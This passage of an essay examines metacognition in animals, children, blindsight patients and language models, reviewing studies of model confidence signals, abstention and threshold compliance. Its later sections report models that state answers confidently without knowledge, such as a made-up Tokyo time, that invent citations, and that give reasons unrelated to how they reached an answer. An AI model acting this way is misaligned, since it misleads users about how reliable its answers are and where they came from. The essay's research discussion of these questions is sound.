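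Defenders of animal metacognition have looked for flaws in the details of such models. Crystal replies that the details don't matter, because the models are meant only to show that the data can be explained without metacognition. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor their own thinking, while the evidence on capuchin monkeys remains unclear. They rely on the variety of tests that these animals pass, but Crystal doubts that a consensus settles the question until someone has built an equally explicit model of metacognition and found a case where the two models predict different results.

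Brain damage may offer such a case. Kwok et al. (2019) found that macaques need part of the upper prefrontal cortex to judge whether their memories are right. Subias and colleagues take this and similar studies to show that monkeys with damage there can remember something and yet behave as if they didn't. If a memory's strength directly affected the decision to decline, an intact memory should produce sensible decisions. A defender of the simple model could answer that the damage changes how attractive declining is, but would then have to explain separately how the brain sets that attractiveness.

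The rat in the model answers mostly when it is likely to be right, but it has no representation of what it knows. Like Henderson and Horgan's biologist, it is therefore a counterexample to premise 3 of the argument for self-access, whichever account is true of monkeys.

### Anxiety, or a feeling about one's own thinking

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who has long opposed the idea of animal metacognition, defends the deflationary view that the animals' states are about the world, not their own minds. Crystal and Foote summarise his distinction as one between "world-directed" and "self-directed" explanations. On his account, an animal on a difficult trial judges the available actions to be risky, or feels anxious, and declining relieves the anxiety. An ape that looks into a tube may be curious about where the food is. Neither has to be aware of its own ignorance. Josef Perner, a developmental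 psychologist, similarly distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it, so an animal can be uncertain, and act accordingly, without knowing that it is uncertain.

The philosopher Joëlle Proust takes a position between this and full introspection. Proust (2019) brings together the research on animals and children, which researchers usually keep apart. On her view, a mind can evaluate its own activity through feelings, such as a feeling of knowing or of uncertainty. These feelings depend on how the activity is going, for example how fluently an answer comes to mind. They guide a decision to answer, wait or look again without requiring any concept of knowledge or belief. Proust calls this *procedural* metacognition. The other kind, which Carruthers and Perner regard as genuine metacognition, consists of thoughts such as "I don't know where it is".

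Proust and Carruthers can agree that a monkey has an unpleasant feeling when its memory fails, but they disagree about what the feeling evaluates. Carruthers takes it to be a response to the prospect of losing a peanut, while Proust takes it to be a response to how the attempt to remember is going. Some evidence favours Proust, though it doesn't exclude Carruthers's reading. Subias and colleagues describe monkeys that misjudged how well they had done because of indirect cues, such as how alike the pictures were. People make comparable mistakes when something is easy to process. But a monkey that had learned to expect fewer rewards after certain cues would make such mistakes too.

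If Proust is right, there is a level between Ben's silence and Clara's "I don't know". A reasoner at this level has a signal about its own thinking and can use it in many different tasks. The signal can mislead, though, because an answer may come to mind easily for reasons unrelated to its truth.

### Children who act on ignorance they don't report

In a 2016 study by Louise Goupil and colleagues, 20-month-old infants had to remember where a toy was hidden and point to the place. Some could ask a parent for help without speaking, while others had to decide by themselves. Those who could ask for help made fewer mistakes, and they asked mainly when the choice was difficult. Unlike a monkey pressing a button, they were also communicating with another person. But an infant with no strong inclination to point either way might turn to a parent as it would in any awkward moment. Meyer, Proft and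 colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, class such behaviour as sensitivity to uncertainty, which falls short of representing oneself as not knowing.

Much older children can fail to admit ignorance when someone asks them directly. Michaela Rohwer, Daniela Kloo and Josef Perner reported in 2012 on a task in which an experimenter shows a child two toys and then hides one of them in a box, out of the child's sight. Most children under six say they know what is in the box when asked. In one of the experiments, three-year-olds correctly said they didn't know on only about 22% of trials. Yet the same children usually admit ignorance if they haven't seen any toys beforehand.

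A child who judged her knowledge by whether an answer comes to mind would behave in this way. If she has seen no toys, nothing comes to mind and she says she doesn't know. If she has seen a car and a ball, "car" comes to mind and she says she does. The same rule works for Ben, but seeing the toys brings to mind an answer that the child hasn't learned. To answer correctly, she has to consider where her answer came from and notice that she never saw which toy went into the box. Rohwer and her colleagues concluded that children don't properly understand how knowledge depends on its source until about the age of six.

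Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, tested whether children who wrongly claim to know something can still act on their ignorance. They asked 36 children aged three and four to tell a man which toy was in a box, and allowed them to decline. The children agreed to tell him on 63% of trials when they knew which toy it was, 47% when they knew it was one of two, and 33% when they had no idea. They also shrugged, tilted their heads or looked away more often than when answering questions about their knowledge. When the experimenter later asked whether they knew which of the two toys was inside, the same children tended to say they did.

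This pattern is what we would expect if uncertainty can affect action directly. A child torn between "car" and "ball" is weakly inclined to say each, and competition between these inclinations, or an uneasy feeling, may be enough to keep her from speaking. To report her ignorance, she also needs the word "know", some grasp of what counts as knowing, and a reason to apply that standard to an answer she already has in mind. But the experiment scores the children's actions generously. They also declined on 37% of the trials on which they knew the answer, perhaps out of shyness, and the scoring counts a shy child who declines in the two-toy condition as recognising her ignorance.

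The gap between action and report may also be smaller than these studies suggest. When an experimenter has just hidden a toy, it is strange for her to ask "Do you know what's inside?" because she already knows the answer. Meyer and colleagues instead had the question come from a partner who hadn't seen the hiding and needed the child's advice to win a sticker. In a warm-up, the children learned that it was all right not to know.

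| Three-year-olds in Meyer and colleagues' experiments | Said they didn't know, when they had seen only the possible toys | Said they didn't know, when they could see which toy it was |
|---|---|---|
| Partner asks, blurred window in the box | 81% | 2% |
| Partner asks, no window | 63% | 3% |
| Experimenter asks, no window | 45% | 5% |

Around 90% of the correct admissions to a partner came in reply to the first question, so the children weren't just changing their answers under pressure. Meyer and colleagues had expected cooperation to make the difference, but the drop from 63% to 45% wasn't statistically significant. Even when the experimenter asked, the children gave about twice as many correct answers as those in Rohwer's study, perhaps because they could compare the transparent side of the box with the opaque one. So three-year-olds can often represent and report their own ignorance,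 but they don't reliably do so whenever it would help.

### Blindsight

Unlike the child who says "I know" without the information to settle the question, people with blindsight have the information but deny it. Damage to the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes, can leave someone blind in part of the visual field. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, some of these patients can tell an X from an O in the blind area, judge the slope of a line, or locate an object when made to guess. They do well above chance, while insisting that they saw nothing or had only some non-visual awareness. Some can also reach for objects correctly or walk around obstacles without being prompted.

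Blindsight patients' answers are more accurate than chance, but most of the patients regard them as guesses, much like Sosa's eye-test patient. Suppose such a patient would be right 80% of the time, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 3. Answering every question would earn him 20 points per hundred questions. If he trusts his belief that he is guessing, he will decline them all and earn nothing. An experimenter with a record of his scores could make a better decision for him.

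The patient could also learn his scores and start to trust his guesses, as the expert chick sexer trusts hers, but the scores would only tell him how often he is right, not which guesses are right. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* discusses a well-known patient, GY, who was sometimes highly confident about stimuli in his blind area, though his confidence was generally a poor guide to which of his answers were right. The paper reproduces this pattern in an artificial neural network trained to recognise images. When the activity in its first layer was cut to 1% of the normal level, the network kept a substantial ability to tell images apart, but its confidence no longer predicted its success. The network had nothing resembling a belief that it was blind, so a system can lose this information about its own reliability without any change in its beliefs about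 itself.

Some researchers suspect that patients do have faint visual experiences but are reluctant to call them seeing. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* notes that a few patients have reported such experiences under particular conditions. If reluctance were the whole explanation, blindsight would be a gap between what patients represent and what they report, and they would have more self-access than they admit. But a patient who was merely cautious should give lower confidence ratings overall, while still rating his right answers higher than his wrong ones, and GY's ratings don't show that pattern. *Deflating inflation* objects that confidence ratings can't be assumed to reveal what a patient's visual experience is like. This objection matters a great deal for theories of consciousness, but less for whether a patient can tell which of his answers to rely on.

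The opposite pattern also occurs. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) asked 450 people to judge whether strings of letters obeyed hidden rules, and to rate their confidence. They used some of each person's answers to identify the people who did no better than chance, then examined those people's remaining answers. These people were still at chance, but they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

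A person's confidence can track her accuracy even when her answers are no better than chance overall. Suppose she answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 right. She is confident in 50 of her answers, of which 30 are right, and doubtful about the other 50, of which 20 are right. Her doubtful answers are worse than chance, and if she reversed them all she would get 60 right in total. Her doubts therefore contain information about the letters that she didn't use when answering.

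## What language models register about their knowledge, and what they tell the user

Like the people who judged strings of letters, a language model may have information about its answers that it doesn't use. It may have an *internal signal*, meaning activity that differs according to whether its answer is likely to be right. A model can have this signal without using it to decide whether to answer or abstain, and can use it without truthfully telling the user how likely the answer is to be right. Frank, for instance, may sense which dates he has learned but give all 100 answers in the same firm tone.

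In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models could partly predict whether their own answers were right. Terven and colleagues based their simple filter on the paper's method of asking a model whether its own answer is true. This is evidence that the model has a signal about whether it is right, but not that it uses the signal, because a program outside the model reads the score and applies the threshold.

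### Whether confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use the signal themselves. They turned 1,000 short factual questions into multiple-choice questions. One was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the four options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. The models had to reply with a single number, without writing out any reasoning first.

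In Phase 1 the models could not abstain, and the experimenters measured their confidence in two ways. *Calibrated confidence* is the probability the model gave to the option it chose, rescaled to match its success rate on 1,000 other questions. For *stated confidence*, the experimenters showed the model the question again with its earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

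Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on 56.6%. The lower its calibrated confidence had been in Phase 1, the more likely it was to abstain. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues checked three rival explanations for the abstentions: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text, and the question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

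GPT-4o still used its confidence rather badly. In Phase 2 it answered 434 of the 1,000 questions and got 69% of those right, compared with 64% when it had to answer all 1,000. On the questions used for rescaling, its calibrated confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one about 90% of the time. If its confidence ranked the test questions equally well, at least 81% of its 434 most confident answers must have been right. Part of the shortfall may come from changed answers, since adding the fifth option altered which of the other four it favoured on 18% of questions.

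Phase 3 intervened inside Gemma, whose internal activity researchers can read and change.

1. They recorded the activity just before Gemma answered, on 25 questions where its confidence was high and 25 where it was low. It had answered all 50 correctly.
2. They subtracted the average activity on the low-confidence questions from the average on the high-confidence ones. The result is a direction in which the activity can move.
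3. On 500 other questions, they pushed the activity along this direction or against it.

Without interference, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. This fell to 7% when it was pushed hardest towards high confidence and rose to 66.5% when it was pushed hardest towards low confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to confidence moving between the fifth option and the four answers, and about a quarter to a change in how confidence affected abstention.

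This shows that something inside Gemma causes it to answer or abstain, but it is less clear that this is an estimate of being right. In step 1, "high confidence" meant a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option. A direction built from that gap may reflect only a readiness to answer. The simple model of the rat, in which tendencies to press different levers compete, would react in the same way if someone weakened its tendency to decline. Gemma's accuracy is another reason for caution. It got 59% right when it answered only a third of the questions and 54% right when it answered nearly all of them, so about half of the answers it withheld would have been right.

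In Phase 4 the experimenters told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence affected its choices about as much as the threshold did. But it was far more cautious than the instruction required. According to the formula that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its choices, it had to be about 60% confident to answer half the time when the threshold was 10%, and 80% confident when the threshold was 46%. Gemma hardly ever abstained under the original wording, so the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases and kept one under which it always abstained at a threshold of 100%.

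### What stated confidence adds

Stated confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, each measure helped to predict abstention even after the experimenters had controlled for the other. The two were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, activity just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in calibrated confidence. Activity before Gemma had processed the four options accounted for almost none of the variation in either.

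Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model registers how strongly it favours its answer and also evaluates that answer, and that both affect whether it abstains. They say their results don't prove this. A simpler explanation is that both measures are imperfect readings of the same thing. Two faulty thermometers in a room can together predict when people will open a window better than either does alone, even though the room has only one temperature. The recordings from Gemma are some evidence against this explanation, because they predicted much of the variation in each measure that the other measure didn't.

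Whether any of this amounts to self-access depends on what the signal represents. *What forms could introspective systems take?* (Kammerer and Frankish, 2023) defines introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behaviour. The system need not represent the states *as* mental. This definition is liberal, and the experiments partly meet its requirement of control. But a strong tendency to choose option 2 is a state of the model, not a representation of one. Stated confidence is a better candidate, because the model has its own earlier answer in context and assesses it. Even then, the assessment may be about Frank Rosenblatt's award rather than the model.

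### Whether models obey a stated scoring rule

GPT-4o at least moved in the right direction when the threshold changed. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that smaller models often don't. The main tests used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 versions taken from different stages of training. A prompt told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. A right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one 0, and abstaining would earn points equal to the threshold (0.75 for a threshold of 75%). In half of the tests, Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

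| | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly *less* often when the rule required more confidence. Some models declined a question at a threshold of 50% but answered it at 90%, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. Models made inconsistent decisions of this kind on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case.

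Pessimism can't explain the top row, though the bottom row could in principle come from very pessimistic models following their instructions. A version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 50%, which would be correct if it gave each of those answers less than an even chance of being right. When it had to answer those 483 questions, it got 32% right.

Moon then removed the need for a signal by supplying the probability. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and gave the rule. An answer with a stated probability of 70%, for example, should have been released at a threshold of 50% and withheld at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4,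 scored 0.46 and 0.31 with their answers in view. But when they had to judge their own answers unaided, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed how often they abstained by only about 3 percentage points. Some of the small models' decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so failure to apply the rule does not fully explain their low scores.

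The small models did have a usable signal of whether their answers were right. Moon asked them whether their answers were true, rescaled the resulting probabilities, and had an outside program apply the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the program released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. At 75%, it released 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 90%, it released 4%, of which 89% were right. This rescaling had the advantage of using graded answers from the same collections of questions. When Moon rescaled on one collection and applied the result to another, rarer set of facts, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than if it had released nothing.

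Larger models seem to lie in between. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues gave the same rule to four frontier models, which abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a program that always abstained.

### Attempts to improve abstention

Training might teach a model to use a signal that it has but doesn't use properly. Besides their selector, Terven and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that earn a high score. With a threshold of τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ, and abstaining earned 0. They ran this 12 times on Qwen3-14B, varying how they compared responses and whether the reward depended on the threshold in the question. The average score improved with each change they tested, but the runs differed so much that none of the improvements was statistically clear. Raising the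 threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions the trained models answered by only about 2 percentage points, even when the reward had depended on the threshold.

The scoring may make it hard for the model to learn to use the threshold. The method compares several responses to the same question, eight in most runs. At a threshold of 65%, a right answer scores 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At 85%, they score 0.15 and −0.85. The difference is exactly 1 point in both cases, so the model can learn how the threshold changes the penalty for a mistake only when at least one of the responses abstains. The 12 runs took about 24 hours of computing, while training the selector three times took less than 2 hours and gave better results.

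Moon trained OLMo 3 7B more directly, on examples showing which questions to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. A second version, trained on four thresholds, came much closer to what the rule requires, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when the prompt included "Keep your reply to a few words," both versions went back to answering about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

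Moon also tested whether a model learns about itself from this training. A model that learns only which questions are generally hard would do just as well with examples based on another model's right and wrong answers. OLMo did just as well with those examples, but Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with examples based on its own answers. Qwen may therefore have learned something about its own knowledge, though this result comes from a single training run.

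Prompting takes fewer resources. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence and told them that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4. They also gave the models five principles, such as always telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They compared this method with a program that released the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence. The table gives their results on PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts.

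| Model | Plain question: answered, wrong | I-CALM: answered, wrong | Highest stated confidence: answered, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53% | 56%, 36% | 56%, 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100%, 44% | 71%, 32% | 71%, 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68% | 45%, 52% | 45%, 57% |

The second figure in each pair is the share of the given answers that were wrong. I-CALM reduces this share for every model, but the models also answer far fewer questions. Zong and colleagues made the models guess after each abstention, so they could count how many correct answers had been withheld. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong, and also 19% of those it would have got right. For this model, the outside program did slightly better than the prompt. Merely inviting models to say "I don't know" had much less predictable effects, and led Llama to answer only 0.2% of the questions.

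The announced points affect behaviour without the model calculating what they imply. With the standard points, GPT-5 mini should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. If a mistake loses 100 points, it should answer only above 99%. Yet in a test of extreme payoffs, about 42% of its answers were wrong in both cases. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, it should never have answered. It abstained more often, but still answered about two thirds of the questions it could get right.

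*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar 2026) cites a comparison by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason reduced their ability to abstain by 24% on average. Ravikumar also separates abstaining for lack of knowledge from refusing for safety. A model that refuses more requests for dangerous chemistry has not become better at recognising what it doesn't know, so a count of all refusals is a poor measure of either.

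### What a guessing rate measures

Users see the result when a model answers or abstains. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports a "hallucination rate" for its AA-Omniscience test. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

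The difference between Astra and Argon doesn't show that Argon can tell when it doesn't know and Astra can't, because the two may just have different thresholds. Frank can tell his better answers from his worse ones and Edith can't, but each can adopt any threshold.

| Responder | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, answering everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
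| Frank, answering above 75% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Edith, answering everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Edith, answering above 75% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Frank's rate falls from 100% to 9% although his internal signal is the same in both rows. Edith gets a perfect rate by saying nothing. The rate therefore measures how willing a model is to guess, which depends on its training and instructions as well as its signal. Moon's added line raised small models' abstention rate from 20% to 91% without changing the models.

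A better test of the signal would make the model answer the questions it abstained from, as Zong and colleagues did, and count how many it got right. The guessing rate still matters to a reader. If a model fails to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, a guessing rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers, and a rate of 4% means one or two.

### The polite liar

Several philosophers and social scientists have drawn larger conclusions from answers that carry no sign of doubt. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that the problem comes from training on human ratings:

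1. People who rate a model's responses prefer full and confident answers to admissions of uncertainty.
2. Developers train the model to produce responses that people rate highly.
3. So the model learns to sound as if it knows, whether or not it does.

DeVilling compares models' statements to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. DeVilling doesn't accuse models of intending to deceive. In one example, a model without access to a clock says that it is 3:47 PM in Tokyo. It doesn't disclose that it can't know the time until the user objects.

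Moon's comparison of training stages gives DeVilling's argument some support. In all four families of models, training on preferences between responses made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by 9 percentage points on average, but hardly changed their accuracy or their ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. So this training seems to have inflated the models' confidence without making it much less informative. But the same stage of training also improved their scores under the stated rule, which one wouldn't expect from the argument.

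DeVilling's charge that models are "indifferent to truth" is too strong for the ones Kumaran and colleagues tested, because those models abstained partly on the basis of a confidence signal that tracked accuracy. The charge is more convincing as a criticism of models' responses. Even a perfectly calibrated internal signal can't help users when every response reads "The answer is X".

### Machines as speakers or as instruments

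Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't pass on knowledge in the way people do when they tell one another things. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the listener, which is a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.
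2. In a joint conversation, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return.
3. Nobody owes it to a language model. Someone who closes the window halfway through a reply has nothing to apologise for.
4. So language models don't have discursive respect, and aren't cooperative speakers.
5. To assert something, in the sense that matters here, takes the ability to pass on knowledge as a cooperative speaker. So language models can't make assertions.

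No experiment on confidence could refute this argument, because even a model that abstained perfectly would presumably be owed no apology. That may be a weakness, since a disposition to serve a listener's aims seems separable from a right to be treated well in return. Almotahari answers that a state without this moral significance would not be the one that explains human conversation.

Some evidence suggests that models neglect what the listener believes, which a cooperative speaker should attend to. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study by James Zou and colleagues of 24 models. When a user said "I believe that…", the newer models were 34% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. With "Mary believes that…", they did almost as well on false beliefs as on true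 ones. They could evidently represent a false belief, but often didn't respond to it as the user's own.

Almotahari allows that people may learn from a language model as they learn from a reliable clock, or as animals learn from one another's signals. The experiments are more relevant to this proposal. A person can rely on a clock that is nearly always right, or on one that goes blank when it fails. The models in these experiments are often wrong, so on hard questions a user would have to rely on them to decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. Moon's trained models stopped declining when asked to be brief.

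### Epistemia and machine knowledge

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term *Epistemia* for cases where plausible language replaces the evaluation of a claim, so that users feel they have an answer without having judged it. They combine this idea with the claim that language models have no metacognition at all, but the two need separate assessment.

There is evidence against the claim that language models lack metacognition. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence helps to predict when it abstains, and that its activity before the answer predicts its stated confidence. We would expect neither result if "I'm not sure" were only a form of words. The models also abstained when given the chance, which is hard to reconcile with the slogan that they "must predict". Someone could still follow Carruthers and reserve the word "metacognition" for thoughts about knowledge as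 such, but by that standard many animals would lack it too.

The claim about users could still hold despite this, since Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that Epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate and well calibrated. Only experiments on people could test that claim. It also seems too broad, because a reader who looks up a date in an encyclopedia also receives a finished answer and usually doesn't check it. If a model marks one date "90%" and another "50%", a historian has a reason to check the second, and such checking is part of judging. So truthful reports of confidence should reduce the problem, even if they don't remove it.

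Other philosophers prefer to widen the idea of knowledge. Paul (2026) argues for a distinct kind of machine knowledge, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire *tacit* knowledge in Martin Davies's sense. On such a view, a model could know that Paris is the capital of France without meeting Sellars's requirement that a knower be able to recognise the authority of what she says.

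The experiments fit the idea that models contain more information than they can use. Moon's outside program picked out mostly correct answers from models that could not apply a threshold themselves. Even if these models tacitly knew how reliable they were, it does not follow that this knowledge was available to the user. Similarly, a trainee chick sexer may know which chicks are male before she has learned her results, but a farmer would still be unwise to buy chicks on her word alone.

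### Whether the cited grounds produced the answer

A model that answers "1742, according to the parish register" gives the historian a source to check. But the register may have had nothing to do with the answer, just as the colour of the socks had nothing to do with people's choices. A cited source certainly had nothing to do with the answer if it doesn't exist, and DeVilling describes models that invent authors, journals and reference numbers in perfect format.

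Even if the cited source exists, the model's answer may have come from somewhere else. A model might have learned the date from a family-history website and cite the register because dates of this kind usually come from registers. The citation could then support the correct wedding date but misstate where the model got it. When a program has put a page of the register into the prompt, we can test whether the model relied on it by changing the date on the page to 1745 and asking again. If the model still says 1742 and cites the page, the page didn't determine its answer.

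Grounds that the model acquired in training are harder to test, because nobody can remove them by changing a line in a prompt. An experimenter would have to intervene inside the model, as Kumaran and colleagues did in Phase 3. But they altered Gemma's confidence, not whatever led it to prefer one answer to another, so their results don't show where its answers came from. Their findings on stated confidence suggest caution about reasons that a model gives after answering. The models stated their confidence in a separate run, with the answer already in front of them, and it only loosely matched the confidence behind the original answer. A model that gives its reasons after answering can likewise read its answer and write whatever would support it.

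Reasons written *before* the answer can affect it, because each new word depends on the text so far, but they may not. A model may be likely to answer 1742 from the start and write an argument that leads there. The historian could test this by changing a step of the argument so that it points to 1745, and letting the model continue from there. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on the argument.
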